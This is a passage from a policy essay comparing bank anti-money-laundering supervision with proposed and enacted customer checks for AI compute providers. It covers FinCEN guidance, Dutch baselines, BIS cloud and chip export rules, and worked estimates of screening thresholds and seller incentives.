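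Informal criticism is a more serious gap. FinCEN excludes an examiner's observations, suggestions and other informal comments from its definition of a significant action, so an examiner could make them without telling FinCEN. Yet it also lists such comments among the ways a bank may learn that its programme isn't working, and a bank that doesn't respond reasonably to such a warning risks formal action. In the pensioner example, the examiner could "suggest" the old threshold, and the bank might well restore it because it would know that ignoring her might count against it later. Most disagreements between banks and examiners never get beyond this informal stage, where the proposal protects banks least.

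### Does deference shelter neglect?

Telling examiners to respect a bank's judgement may protect banks that don't want to look for criminals. TD Bank executives could have described their flat budget as a decision about where to use resources. FinCEN has a good answer for that case, because its proposal doesn't protect a bank that leaves whole types of transactions unmonitored or fails to act on repeated warnings from its own auditors, and TD Bank did both.

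This argument is less convincing for a bank that deliberately avoids warnings by choosing a lenient tester, keeping few statistics and making it awkward for staff to raise concerns. FinCEN tries to prevent this by requiring independent tests and by holding a bank responsible for what it should have known. But it also says that auditors, like examiners, should not replace the bank's judgement with their own. If both defer to the bank, there may be nobody to tell it that its view of risk is wrong.

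Deference could also overcorrect. In the earlier example, the right number of checks was ten, examiners might demand nine, ten or eleven, and the bank did eleven to be safe. Suppose a bank may now fall two checks short before the failure is material. Examiners then in effect demand seven, eight or nine, and the bank does nine, which is one too few. Whether that is better than one too many depends on the customer, since a missing check matters more for an anonymous company than for a pensioner.

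### Answers to common questions

A regulator can also leave the rules alone and explain what they don't require. In October 2025 FinCEN and the bank regulators published answers to four questions about suspicious activity reports. They wanted to stop firms from spending effort on work that gives investigators nothing important. Three of the answers remove work that many banks had thought necessary:

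- A bank doesn't have to report a customer merely because his cash deposits are close to $10,000.
- After it reports a customer, it doesn't have to carry out a separate review to see whether the activity has continued.
- It doesn't have to write down why it decided not to file a report.

The first answer would help the restaurant owner who goes to the bank whenever his safe contains about $9,000. The bank can leave him alone if nothing else is odd, but it still has to consider structuring if his cash takings have doubled while his card receipts stayed flat. Launderers therefore learn almost nothing they can use from the answer.

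Under the third answer, the bank no longer has a duty to keep a note when it closes an alert, so an examiner can't treat a missing note as a violation in itself. This may change less than it seems to, because the bank still has a good reason to keep the note. An employee who closes the florist's alert without one saves a few minutes, but if the florist turns out to be a criminal two years later, the employee may have left the bank and nobody will remember why they closed it.

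Later guidance can also weaken an earlier answer. In its April proposal, FinCEN warned banks not to automatically dismiss patterns that look like structuring as of little value to investigators, because they may be linked to drug trafficking or other crimes. A bank can look into deposits without reporting them, so this doesn't contradict the October answer, but a nervous compliance officer who reads both will probably keep filing reports.

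The answers appeared on 9 October 2025. FinCEN's latest full-year count of reports covers the fiscal year that ended nine days earlier, so it can't show whether banks now file fewer.

### The Dutch baselines

Dutch banks tried to settle the details together. In September 2022, a month before the tribunal ruled in bunq's case, DNB published a report called *From recovery to balance*. The "recovery" was the banks' long effort to repair their customer files after supervisors found them inadequate. DNB now wanted banks to do less work on low-risk customers and more on risky ones. After discussions between DNB and the banks, the Dutch Banking Association began publishing industry baselines in 2023, which describe how a bank can apply the law in common situations in proportion to the risk.

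A bank that stops reviewing pensioners' files every three years while all the others continue looks careless when something goes wrong. A shared baseline would let all the banks stop on the same terms. If the supervisor knew those terms beforehand, an examiner would find it harder to single one bank out.

American experience gives some support to the worry that guidance hardens into rules. In 2020 regulators dropped their recommended schedule for updating risk assessments, but FinCEN still finds that banks with a single, standalone assessment generally do it once a year. Banks have also complained that examiners may expect them to apply 2011 guidance on financial models to their anti-money-laundering software. FinCEN shares some of their concerns and thinks such guidance may be poorly suited to this use.

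When guidance becomes a de facto rule, the amount of harm depends on what the guidance contains. If it lists recommended checks, every bank has to do them all, even one that had found something better. If it lists checks that banks may skip, low-risk customers get lighter treatment everywhere, as intended. But some banks will skip a check they needed, and large banks may write baselines that suit their own systems. DNB can reduce the risk of banks skipping needed checks by continuing to ask whether a bank has unusual customers.

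It is hard to say how well the baselines have worked. The number of Dutch reports fell in 2025, but mainly because of credit-card transactions. DNB fined bunq in 2025 for conduct from before the report came out, so the fine doesn't show that DNB ignored its own advice.

### Safe harbours and permission in advance

A safe harbour goes further than a baseline, because a firm that meets its conditions won't face a penalty, whatever happens later. Takáts suggested one for banks with good reporting records. Lawmakers could also offer one to any bank that had taken every step on a specified list.

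Banks can easily treat such a list as a checklist and do nothing beyond it. Criminals can read the list too, and they will look for customers who meet its conditions. A condition such as "an old account that receives only a pension" is hard for a fraudster to fake, but he can recruit the widower who holds one.

A limit on the amount makes this much less attractive. Suppose the safe harbour covers a pensioner's account only while it receives no more than $1,000 a month besides the pension. A launderer who wanted to move $1 million in a year would need 84 such accounts, each with a pensioner who might talk to a relative or a bank employee. The $4,000 transfers to the widower would have fallen outside the safe harbour from the start. The limit is easy to understand, and it is useful to banks because so many harmless payments are small.

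Britain came closest to testing a clearer standard in 2023, when it raised the limit for payments without consent. Requests for consent then fell, with no marked effect on the value of assets denied to criminals. Other things changed too, but this is better evidence than exists for the other remedies. It also suggests that fixed limits work best where the possible harm is small, so difficult customers still have to be judged case by case.

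Those customers might benefit from approval in advance. Before it raised the alert threshold, the pensioners' bank could have sent its regulator the sample of 500 alerts and asked for an answer that would bind later examiners. At that point neither side would know about the widower, so hindsight could not affect the decision. Examiners might be able to handle the workload. By FinCEN's figures, the United States has about 8,600 federally regulated banks and credit unions and between 8,000 and 10,000 federal examiners with anti-money-laundering duties, so one request a year from each bank would come to about one per examiner.

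The harder problem is that whoever approves the plan will share the blame if it fails, so a cautious regulator could refuse, delay, or demand so many conditions that the bank gives up. Lawmakers could respond by setting a deadline after which silence counts as approval, and by limiting the approval to the facts the bank disclosed. If the bank later learned that fraudsters were recruiting its pensioner customers, it would have to seek approval again. Under FinCEN's proposal, the regulator has to consult before it acts against a bank, but the bank gets no advance approval for changes to its checks.

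A regulator can also give the same permission to every bank at once. The existing American rule required a bank to identify and verify a company's beneficial owners each time the company opened another account. FinCEN granted relief from this in February 2026 and proposed in November to make it permanent. According to Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026), the bank would still have to repeat the check if it learned facts that reasonably cast doubt on the earlier information, or if its own risk-based procedures called for it. This would spare honest companies some paperwork without letting a company that has changed hands rely on the old check indefinitely.

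The same November proposal also shows how permission to do more can leave banks less certain of what to do. It would expressly allow them to ask beneficial owners about their immigration status and right to work where "risk indicators or supervisory concerns" justify it, but it defines neither term. According to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026), banks would have no general duty to ask, but the express mention may still make compliance difficult. Crowell & Moring warns that banks that do ask could face discrimination claims. Banks may therefore question too many owners for fear of their examiners, or question none for fear of lawsuits, even when they have good reason to ask.

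## Which risk indicators could a compute provider use?

Banks use risk indicators mostly to find dirty money, but a compute provider (a company that rents out the computing power of AI chips) would have to look for several kinds of misuse that have little in common.

A developer might train a very capable AI model outside agreed limits. Few such limits exist so far, but a law or treaty could, for example, forbid training above a certain size until the developer has tested its previous model for dangerous abilities. The largest training runs take tens of thousands of chips, so the provider would almost certainly notice the order, though it might not know that the customer had skipped the tests.

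A party barred from buying certain chips, such as a company that supplies a foreign army, might rent them instead. Its work could look like any other customer's, because the only problem is who is renting.

A criminal or foreign intelligence service preparing a cyberattack may need only a few rented machines, which the attacker can abandon after a week and replace with machines from another company.

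Volume therefore helps to find large training runs and ownership helps to find barred parties, but neither helps much to find a hacker with a false name and a small account. If a provider combined all its indicators into one score, as banks do, a barred company with a modest order and a good payment record could easily be rated low-risk.

### A threshold for large customers

Egan and Heim (2023) designed the scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* mainly around large training runs. Providers would check only customers whose rented chips carry out more than a set total number of operations (individual calculations). They suggested starting with a threshold of about the number that developers had used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.

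A customer well below the threshold would notice nothing. For a customer above it, the provider would identify the company and its directors, senior managers and beneficial owners, and compare their details with government registers. It would also ask in general terms what the computing power is for. Most companies of that size have already given their bank the same documents.

The provider can estimate a customer's total compute use from its billing records, because it charges for each chip by the hour. Egan and Heim suggest warning customers at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and a customer that reached 100% without passing the checks would lose access. They expect few customers to come close to the threshold without crossing it. Most use very little compute, and the few who train leading models need so many chips that they have to negotiate with a sales team first.

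The provider would also report customers that match a "high-risk" profile, which the government would define. Egan and Heim's suggestions include:

- a place on a sanctions or export blacklist;
- owners, board members or managers with strong ties to a country of concern, including managers who hold a post at a research institution there;
- connections from such a country, or large flows of data to or from it;
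- funding from an unclear source;
- a request for far more computing power than developers normally use for the best current models.

A provider can look up whether a customer is on a blacklist, but ties to a country are a matter of degree, and AI research is very international. An American start-up whose chief scientist also teaches in Beijing would match the profile, as might a company with many users in China. Egan and Heim don't estimate how many honest customers each factor would flag. They also use FATF's list of high-risk countries, which in August 2023 consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. The list adds little because all three are already under American arms embargoes.

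### The 2024 proposal for cloud companies

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, proposed a rule that would have covered far more customers and required less information about each. Under *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (BIS, 2024), American cloud companies would have had to collect every customer's name, address, email address, telephone number and means of payment, and the IP addresses from which the customer uses the account. The companies would then have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, including anyone who owns at least 25% of a customer.

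Each company would decide how to verify its customers' identities, based on its own risk assessment. The assessment would cover the services it offers, the ways customers can open an account, the identifying information available and the customer base. The services, account-opening methods and customer base resemble the product, delivery-channel and customer factors that European banks use.

The proposal covered accounts of any size, including free trials, so it could reach the small accounts that attackers use. But the company would have to verify only foreign customers, and would decide who was foreign from details it had not verified. A hacker abroad could therefore avoid verification by claiming to be in the United States. BIS asked for comments on whether the details would be enough to tell foreign customers from American ones.

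Cloud companies would also have to report foreign customers who might train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. BIS asked the public which red flags should create a presumption that a customer was training such a model. It defined a red flag only as a pattern or activity that indicates possible malicious cyber activity, which gives companies very few specific signs to look for.

Some commenters on an earlier outline of the rule thought attackers were clever enough to get past any identity check. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, told BIS that the proposal had "fatal flaws" and would harm users who value their privacy.

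The proposal appears to have stalled. Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that called for the duty to report training runs. The identity checks were based on an older order, which he had signed in January 2021, but BIS doesn't seem to have issued a final rule on those either.

### Red flags for chip sellers

BIS has been more specific about companies that buy chips. Its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025) lists 11 red flags based on schemes BIS had found for getting controlled chips to China. Some would work just as well for a company that rents out chips. For example, the customer may have hardly any online presence, give a law firm or virtual office as its address, share an address with a blacklisted company, or refuse to say where its parent company has its headquarters.

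Other flags apply only to physical goods. For example, a chip seller should worry if the data centre receiving the chips can't show that it has enough power and cooling to run them. A compute provider that owns the data centre has no use for this flag. Under another flag, the seller should be suspicious of a compute provider that can't confirm that its users aren't headquartered in China.

BIS also flags buyers who received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the export controls began, or who received many more afterwards. A company founded to evade the controls would fit this description, but so would the many honest companies that started working on AI after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A provider that acted on this flag could end up questioning mostly honest young companies, as a bank might if it flagged every new business.

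A 12-person start-up in Singapore, founded in 2024, with a one-page website and its lawyer's office as its registered address, would match three of the 11 flags, yet it could be honest. A patient offender would rent an office and pay for a better website to match fewer of them.

BIS added to this guidance in January 2026, when it made it easier to get a licence to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to buyers in China (BIS, 2026). According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), those buyers must screen their own customers so that no blacklisted or military-linked party can use the chips remotely. BIS thus relies on companies in China to look for links to the Chinese army that they may not want to find.

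The remote access rule that BIS released in November 2026 depends partly on how much computing power a data centre outside the United States supplies to a company based in China or certain other countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists some arrangements that deserve attention: a large cluster reserved for one customer, an opaque reseller or broker, an affiliate under Chinese control, and capacity spread over linked sites. Katten advises data centres to add up the computing power supplied to each group of related customers. This is better than counting by account, since a company can open as many accounts as it likes.

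### Banks and compute providers compared

Most of the facts a bank uses have a counterpart at a compute provider. The table leaves out anything the provider could learn only by reading the customer's data or code.

| Indicator | What a bank sees | What a compute provider sees | How an innocent customer could trigger it | How a guilty one could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Company registers, beneficial owners | The same | A foreign fund invests in a start-up | Put a respectable front company in between |
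| Location | Addresses, and the countries that money comes from and goes to | Addresses, IP addresses, and where data comes from and goes to | Staff travel, or the company has users abroad | Connect through another country |
| Payment | Everyone who pays the customer or receives money from it | Who pays the bill, and by what means | A foundation pays for a university's research | Pay through a reseller |
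| Stated purpose | Expected turnover, type of business | The customer's statement, and the hardware it orders | A company changes its plans | Name a lawful purpose that needs the same hardware |
| Volume | Number and size of payments | Number and type of chips, hours of use | A new product becomes popular | Split the work among accounts or providers |
| Pattern of use | When money moves, and between whom | When chips are busy, how much power they draw, how much data moves between them | A scientist runs an unusual simulation | Mix the work with something ordinary, or run it more slowly |

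A bank has a big advantage over a compute provider in the rows on payment and pattern of use, because the payments it handles are the laundering itself. It can see, for example, that €300,000 came from a furniture company. A compute provider can see that some chips were busy all night, but not what they calculated. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see what a customer is running. According to Egan and Heim, customers with valuable models would object strongly to anything less private.

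A compute provider can test a customer's stated purpose better than a bank can, because it can compare that purpose with the hardware the customer orders. A customer that says it will run a chatbot but orders 10,000 chips on a single fast network is paying for connections that a chatbot doesn't need. A bank would find it harder to check a customer's claim that an account is for everyday spending.

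### Telling training from serving

Computers that train a model behave differently from computers that serve one, which run the finished model to answer users. In a large training run, thousands of chips each work on part of the data, then combine their results before continuing. This cycle repeats many times, so the chips regularly exchange a lot of data at the same moments, but little of it leaves the building. A company that serves a model can run many separate copies, each on a small group of chips. Data flows in and out all day, and the chips are less busy when users are asleep.

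*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a comment sent to BIS, lists signs of this kind. A provider can look at the type of cluster the customer ordered, the traffic between the chips and to the outside, and whether power use rises and falls in step across all the chips. It could learn more from diagnostic tools that show which kind of program each chip is running, though that comes closer to reading the customer's work. Cloud companies already use some technical monitoring to catch customers who mine cryptocurrency in violation of the terms of service.

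Heim and Egan are confident that providers could recognise very large training runs with few false alarms, but they call their list early research and report no test of it. Large scientific simulations can also keep thousands of chips working in step. Much training now uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results. During those attempts, the chips behave much as they do when serving users.

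Even a perfect detector would show only that a customer is training a large model, which is usually lawful. The provider would still have to find out whether the customer had kept to the limits or who it was working for.

Cyberattacks leave other traces. An attacker searching for weak targets uses the rented machine to start connections, perhaps to thousands of strangers' computers, whereas a company's chatbot receives connections from its users. The provider can see this difference without reading any messages. But security researchers run similar searches for good reasons, and an attacker can slow down to avoid notice. A provider may learn more from a stolen credit card or a victim's complaint than from anything about the chips.

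### What 758 chips can do

The November 2026 rule sets its threshold at 12,000,000 total processing performance (TPP). American export controls use TPP to measure computing power. A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of each operation. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives Nvidia's H100 chip a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them pass the threshold. Five 72-chip racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 system are also enough.

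With 16-bit operations, 12,000,000 TPP is a peak of 12,000,000 / 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If the 758 chips reach 40% of their peak, they carry out 300,000 trillion, or 3 × 10^17, operations per second. Heim and Egan calculated that a training run of 10^26 operations would need about 48,000 H100s, also running at 40% of their peak, to finish in 60 days.

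| Size of training run | With 758 H100s | With 48,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | About 1 year | About 6 days |
| 10^26 operations | About 10.6 years | About 2 months |

The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set an initial reporting threshold of 10^26. A customer who switched to 8-bit operations could roughly halve the times in the table, since an H100 does about twice as many of those per second, though the chip's TPP would stay the same.

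A customer with 758 chips therefore has far too few for the largest training runs. Nobody would wait ten years to train a model, because far better chips would come out in the meantime. At the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed in 2023, the customer would pay about $33 million a year, which a successful software company might spend just to serve its users. If a provider flagged everyone above 12,000,000 TPP as a possible developer of dangerous models, nearly all the flags would be wrong. The threshold is more useful for deciding whose ownership to check, which is roughly how BIS uses it.

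Volume is a much better sign of training at 10^26 operations. Heim and Egan estimated that such a run costs $350 million or more, and counted fewer than a dozen organisations that trained at that scale. The number has presumably grown since, but a provider would still know each of these customers by name.

Bills also overstate how much training a customer has done. They show how many hours the customer had the chips, which the provider can multiply by the chips' peak speed to get an upper limit on the computing power used. For the 758 chips, this limit reaches 80% of 10^25 operations after about four months, so Egan and Heim's second warning would go off when the customer was only a third of the way through a run of that size. Some of the computing power also goes to experiments before the main run. Egan and Heim estimate that developers may use two to four times as much in total as the final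 training takes. The provider should therefore ask the customer about a warning before drawing any conclusion from it.

### Splitting the work

A customer can stay below a compute threshold by splitting an order among providers, much as a restaurant owner might keep each cash deposit below $10,000. For example, a customer who wants 760 H100s can rent 190 from each of four providers. Each provider then sees a quarter of the threshold, too little to trigger even a warning set at 50%.

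How much this hinders the customer depends on the work. It barely affects a company that serves a model, because the copies of the model don't need to communicate with each other. The same is true of an attacker who runs many copies of an existing model to look for weaknesses in software. Training is affected more, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, which is much slower between buildings than within one. Researchers are developing training methods that need less communication, so the protection this slowdown gives may not last.

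Splitting a run across providers becomes impractical for the largest runs. A customer who needed 48,000 H100s and wanted to stay below 758 at each provider would need 64 providers. In its 2024 proposal, BIS counted only about 25 American companies that sold cloud computing directly, although it thought there might be many resellers. The customer would be more likely to succeed by opening 64 accounts under different names with a few providers. Egan and Heim would make each provider responsible for noticing when several accounts belong to one customer.

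To catch customers who use several providers, the providers would have to share customer information, which American competition law may restrict. Egan and Heim suggest using private set intersection for customers close to the threshold. Each company encodes its list of large customers, and the calculation reveals only the names that appear on both lists. But if a customer split its use equally among four providers, the lists would have to include everyone above 25% of the threshold to catch it. A customer that used a different shell company with each provider would also stay hidden unless the lists included the people who own those companies.

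Heim and Egan also propose that the government collect figures every six months on how much computing power customers in each region rent. A sudden rise in small rentals from one country might show that people there were splitting their work, but it wouldn't identify them, and it could just as well come from a boom in honest start-ups.

### A hundred customers to examine

The screen that flagged 50,750 bank customers would be much more manageable for compute providers. Suppose they have 2,000 large customers in total, 5 of whom are offenders. If the screen again catches 80% of offenders and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, it flags 4 offenders and about 100 honest customers.

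Only about 4% of the 104 flagged customers are guilty, so a flag is still a poor reason to refuse anyone. But two or three people could examine all 104 individually in a year, spending 40 hours on each. That is more than a bank can do for a small customer like a florist, and it's enough time to call the customer, visit its office, ask an engineer whether the order makes sense, and find out who is behind the investors.

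Providers might not need the screen. Reviewing all 2,000 customers would take 80,000 hours, or about a year's work for 47 people. At $150 an hour, each review would cost $6,000, about 0.02% of a $33 million annual bill. The fifth offender would then be reviewed too, though good forged papers might still fool the reviewer. For very large customers, fully checking everyone may work better than rating their risk.

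None of this helps with small accounts. Attackers can hide among a million customers who each spend a few hundred dollars. With those customers, a provider faces as many false alarms as a bank does, but has less money per customer to deal with them.

### Learning from very few cases

The 80% and 5% are invented, and compute providers have even less evidence for such figures than banks, which can draw on decades of convictions. Egan and Heim point out that AI has no established bodies for policing access to cloud computing like those finance has for money laundering.

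Some kinds of misuse can have hardly any confirmed cases yet. For example, nobody can have broken a legal limit on training, because none exists. Renting chips abroad to Chinese companies appeared to be lawful until November 2026, although BIS now says its rules had prohibited some of this since 2023. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that export rules didn't cover the service of providing computing power. Providers therefore had little reason to look for such customers or to record what they were like.

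Cyberattacks are different, since BIS based its 2024 proposal on a history of foreign hackers using American cloud services for theft and espionage. There are also the chip-diversion schemes behind the 2025 red flags, but those signs may not carry over well to customers who rent chips, because renting takes only a contract and an internet connection, not the warehouses and freight companies that smugglers need.

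Suppose investigators eventually catch all 5 offenders in the invented pool, and 3 of them used a reseller. With so few cases, the true share of such offenders who use resellers could be anything from about 15% to 95%. The provider can be much more certain of the share among its large customers, because it can count them. If that share is 10%, offenders could be anywhere from 1.5 to 9.5 times as likely to use a reseller as large customers in general. The provider would have to decide how much weight to give the indicator without knowing whether it is almost useless or very good.

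Indicators based on the pattern of use are easier to test, because a provider can test them without finding any offenders. It can train and serve models on its own chips, or monitor customers' workloads with their permission, and count how often its detector confuses training with serving. It could also pay engineers to try to disguise a training run and measure how much this slows the run. These tests would give the provider measured error rates for telling training from serving, which banks lack for most of their indicators. They would not show whether a customer has a hidden owner, such as a parent company in Shenzhen behind the start-up in Singapore.

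## Who would judge a compute provider's checks, and how would providers respond?

Since 19 November 2026, companies that sell advanced AI chips to data centres outside the United States have had to ask who rents the computing power. If a renter has a hidden parent company in Shenzhen, the chip seller can now face legal trouble as well as the data centre. The duty comes from an interim final rule, a type of US regulation that takes effect before the public has commented on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will accept comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

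Under this rule, a data centre checks its customers, and the private company that sells it chips is the first to judge whether those checks are good enough. BIS may later decide that the seller was wrong. The data centre is in a similar position to a bank in a small country that depends on a New York bank for dollar payments.

### When a seller needs a licence

A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre abroad that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP, the peak computing power of about 758 Nvidia H100 chips. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. Sites count together if they share work over a network.

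Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that "knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability. If a seller's sales staff report that a new data centre in Spain will mainly serve a Chinese video company, the seller would have trouble claiming it didn't know, even if it hadn't seen a contract.

A seller might then prefer not to hear such things, so the rule requires it to obtain "sufficient information" about the data centre's checks on its customers and to be able to show that information to BIS, as National Law Review explains. The checks must cover whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre can't or won't answer, whether because its records are poor or because it is hiding a Chinese customer, the seller is presumed to know of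 a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping.

In 2022, the Dutch bank bunq's supervisor had to prove that the bank's checks had failed. The seller here is in a weaker position, because a missing answer from another company is enough to put it at fault.

The duty continues after the sale. WilmerHale notes that it applies to anyone who holds the chips, including a data centre that had no part in importing them. If the Spanish data centre takes on a large Chinese customer next year, it will need its own authorisation. Data centres that were already above the threshold on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

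Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required Chinese chip buyers to screen their customers. This screening is easier to judge beforehand than a seller's own assessment under the November rule. Under the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS decides on each licence application, so it can ask about the screening before any chips are shipped. Under the November rule, a seller that thinks it needs no licence makes that assessment alone, and BIS may never see it.

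### Fixed numbers and open words

The November rule combines a fixed threshold with several terms that somebody has to interpret.

| Subject | What the rule fixes | What somebody still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | More than 12,000,000 TPP | Whether separate sites work as one, and whether to add up unrelated Chinese customers |
| Restricted companies | Headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed country | Who controls a company with many shareholders |
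| Indirect use | Customers that train or supply models for a restricted company also count | What a customer does with its models |
| Exempt use | Systems used only to recommend products or content | Whether a system has any other use |
| The seller's checks | The seller must ask about the data centre's customers and their owners | What information is "sufficient" |

Even the threshold can be read in two ways. Katten describes it as the computing power supplied to *a* restricted company, whereas WilmerHale describes it as the total that restricted companies receive. A data centre that rents 200 H100s to each of five unrelated Chinese companies is well below the threshold on the first reading and above it on the second.

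Ownership is harder still. The licence depends on where the ultimate parent is, but the data centre's checks must cover any direct or indirect ownership or control, and the law firms' summaries mention no minimum shareholding. Suppose an investor in Shanghai holds 4% of a Canadian start-up. The start-up isn't a restricted company, but the checks should reveal the investor, and the seller must then decide what to do about the stake. BIS's 2024 proposal for cloud companies avoided this problem by covering only owners with at least 25%.

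The indirect-use test depends on facts a data centre can't see. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the test can apply when a customer from an unrestricted country provides AI models to a restricted company. For example, a London software firm might rent chips in Spain and sell the resulting model to a Chinese airline. Neither the data centre nor the chip seller would learn of the sale unless the firm told them.

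Some of the uncertainty looks accidental. The rule exempts recommendation systems, but Katten found that the preamble (the official explanation) says their operators need a licence after 90 days. In The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions*, analysts saw several drafting errors and thought the government had rushed the text.

BIS may not be the best authority on what the text means, either, because its officials didn't choose the word "sufficient", which companies may ask them to explain. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas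 data centres* (2026), had never seen such an arrangement.

### A new reading of an old control

BIS also says that a control from 2023 already covered much of this business. It requires a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed country. In the preamble to the new rule, BIS says the requirement has always covered exports to a data centre where such a company uses more than half of the computing power remotely. On this reading, companies that broke the older control should report themselves.

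Lawyers have objected mainly that BIS's position differs from what it used to tell companies. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) cites a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that providing cloud computing capacity fell outside the export rules, a position it confirmed in 2014. WilmerHale adds that BIS had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the agency power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The House has passed the bill but the Senate has not. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deals "contestable".

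BIS has a partial answer, because the 2009 opinion concerned a service, whereas the 2023 control concerns chip exports. A seller who ships chips to Malaysia for a Chinese company's use has still exported them. BIS also warned in May 2025 that supplying chips to a data centre that would train AI models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

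But a red flag about weapons is not a general ban on renting to Chinese companies. As late as June 2026, guidance summarised by Holland & Knight (2026) referred to chips "destined to" companies from the listed countries, and a data-centre owner in Malaysia could reasonably have thought that his own chips were destined to him. A court may well accept BIS's reading of the words "for an entity", but it is much harder to argue that companies had fair notice of that reading.

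The Dutch tribunal took care to judge a tax adviser only on what the adviser knew by a given date. A data centre operator that served a Chinese company in 2024 may have known every relevant fact about its customer without knowing how BIS would later interpret the law.

### What a provider can learn beforehand

Regular inspections have many faults, but a bank that has passed three of them knows roughly what its supervisor will accept.

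BIS, by contrast, decides on licence applications before a sale and investigates possible violations afterwards. American export law allows civil penalties of up to twice the value of a sale, as well as criminal charges for wilful violations. BIS officers visit some foreign buyers, mainly to confirm that goods are where the exporter said they would be. But the rule doesn't set up regular inspections of data centres' customer files, so a seller could rely on poor checks for years before an investigator told it they were inadequate.

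A seller that applies for a licence gets an answer about one data centre. BIS decides case by case, so its decisions give the next applicant little guidance, and an application is an odd way to find out whether a licence is needed at all. BIS can also write to a company to say that certain sales need a licence. These letters are clear, but BIS uses them only to require more of a company, never to confirm that it has checked enough.

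Most sellers will therefore ask a lawyer. The law firm Katten recommends screening customers' owners, getting customers to state how they will use the chips, forbidding resale to restricted companies, and reserving the right to audit customers and end their contracts. This advice is sensible, but a law firm is in much the same position as the bank employee who reported the florist, because nobody will blame it for recommending more documents than necessary.

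### What providers are likely to do

Suppose a seller is selling $30 million of servers to a data centre in Spain that has 5,000 H100s. One of the data centre's customers, a Chinese games company, rents 100 of the H100s. That is 13% of the threshold, so the sale needs no licence as long as no other customers turn out to be Chinese.

Finding out costs the seller $60,000. Suppose there is still a 1 in 500 chance that hidden owners put the data centre over the threshold and that BIS discovers this, judges the checks insufficient and imposes a $60 million penalty. The expected penalty is $120,000, so the sale costs $180,000 in total. Selling to another buyer, with no Chinese customers, would cost $20,000 in checks and $50,000 in delay, or $70,000 in total. The seller chooses the other buyer, even though the first sale would very probably have been lawful.

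The data centre can predict this. At $5 per chip-hour, the games company pays it about $4.4 million a year, out of the $219 million it could earn from all its customers. It will drop the games company rather than risk its supply of new chips.

These figures are invented, and the result depends on other buyers waiting for the servers. If there were none, refusing the customer would cost the seller its whole profit, perhaps $3 million, so it would do the checks instead. Banks also refuse customers who cost more to check than they bring in, but a seller of scarce chips can replace a refused customer almost immediately. De-risking should therefore be worst when chips are scarce and ease as they become more plentiful.

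Sellers are also likely to demand too much paperwork, because the data centre and its customers do most of the work of preparing it. The rule sets no minimum shareholding, so a cautious seller could ask the Canadian start-up to name every investor.

The rule creates no general duty to report suspicious customers, so over-reporting would take a different form than it did at banks. A nervous company would apply for licences it doesn't need, much as British banks asked for consent to harmless payments, or voluntarily disclose past deals that may have been lawful. Sellers must also file monthly reports on exempt sales to American-owned buyers in five countries that BIS considers likely routes for diversion (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil). Because a fixed rule requires these reports, a large number of them wouldn't indicate excessive caution.

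Customers who can't rent from regulated suppliers will look elsewhere. A Chinese company can still rent in the United States, as The Straits Times points out, because a chip that stays in the country is not an export. American authorities could easily question the provider, but the company would still get its computing power. The company could also use Chinese chips, but in May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked violating American rules, and that warning may put off data centres in other countries. Or it could find a small provider that doesn't check its customers.

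Remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026, according to an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reported in Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint predicted in The Standard's *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data center boom, shares slump* (2026) that losing remote access would cause a severe shortage at first and then speed up China's development of its own chips.

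### What they have reportedly done

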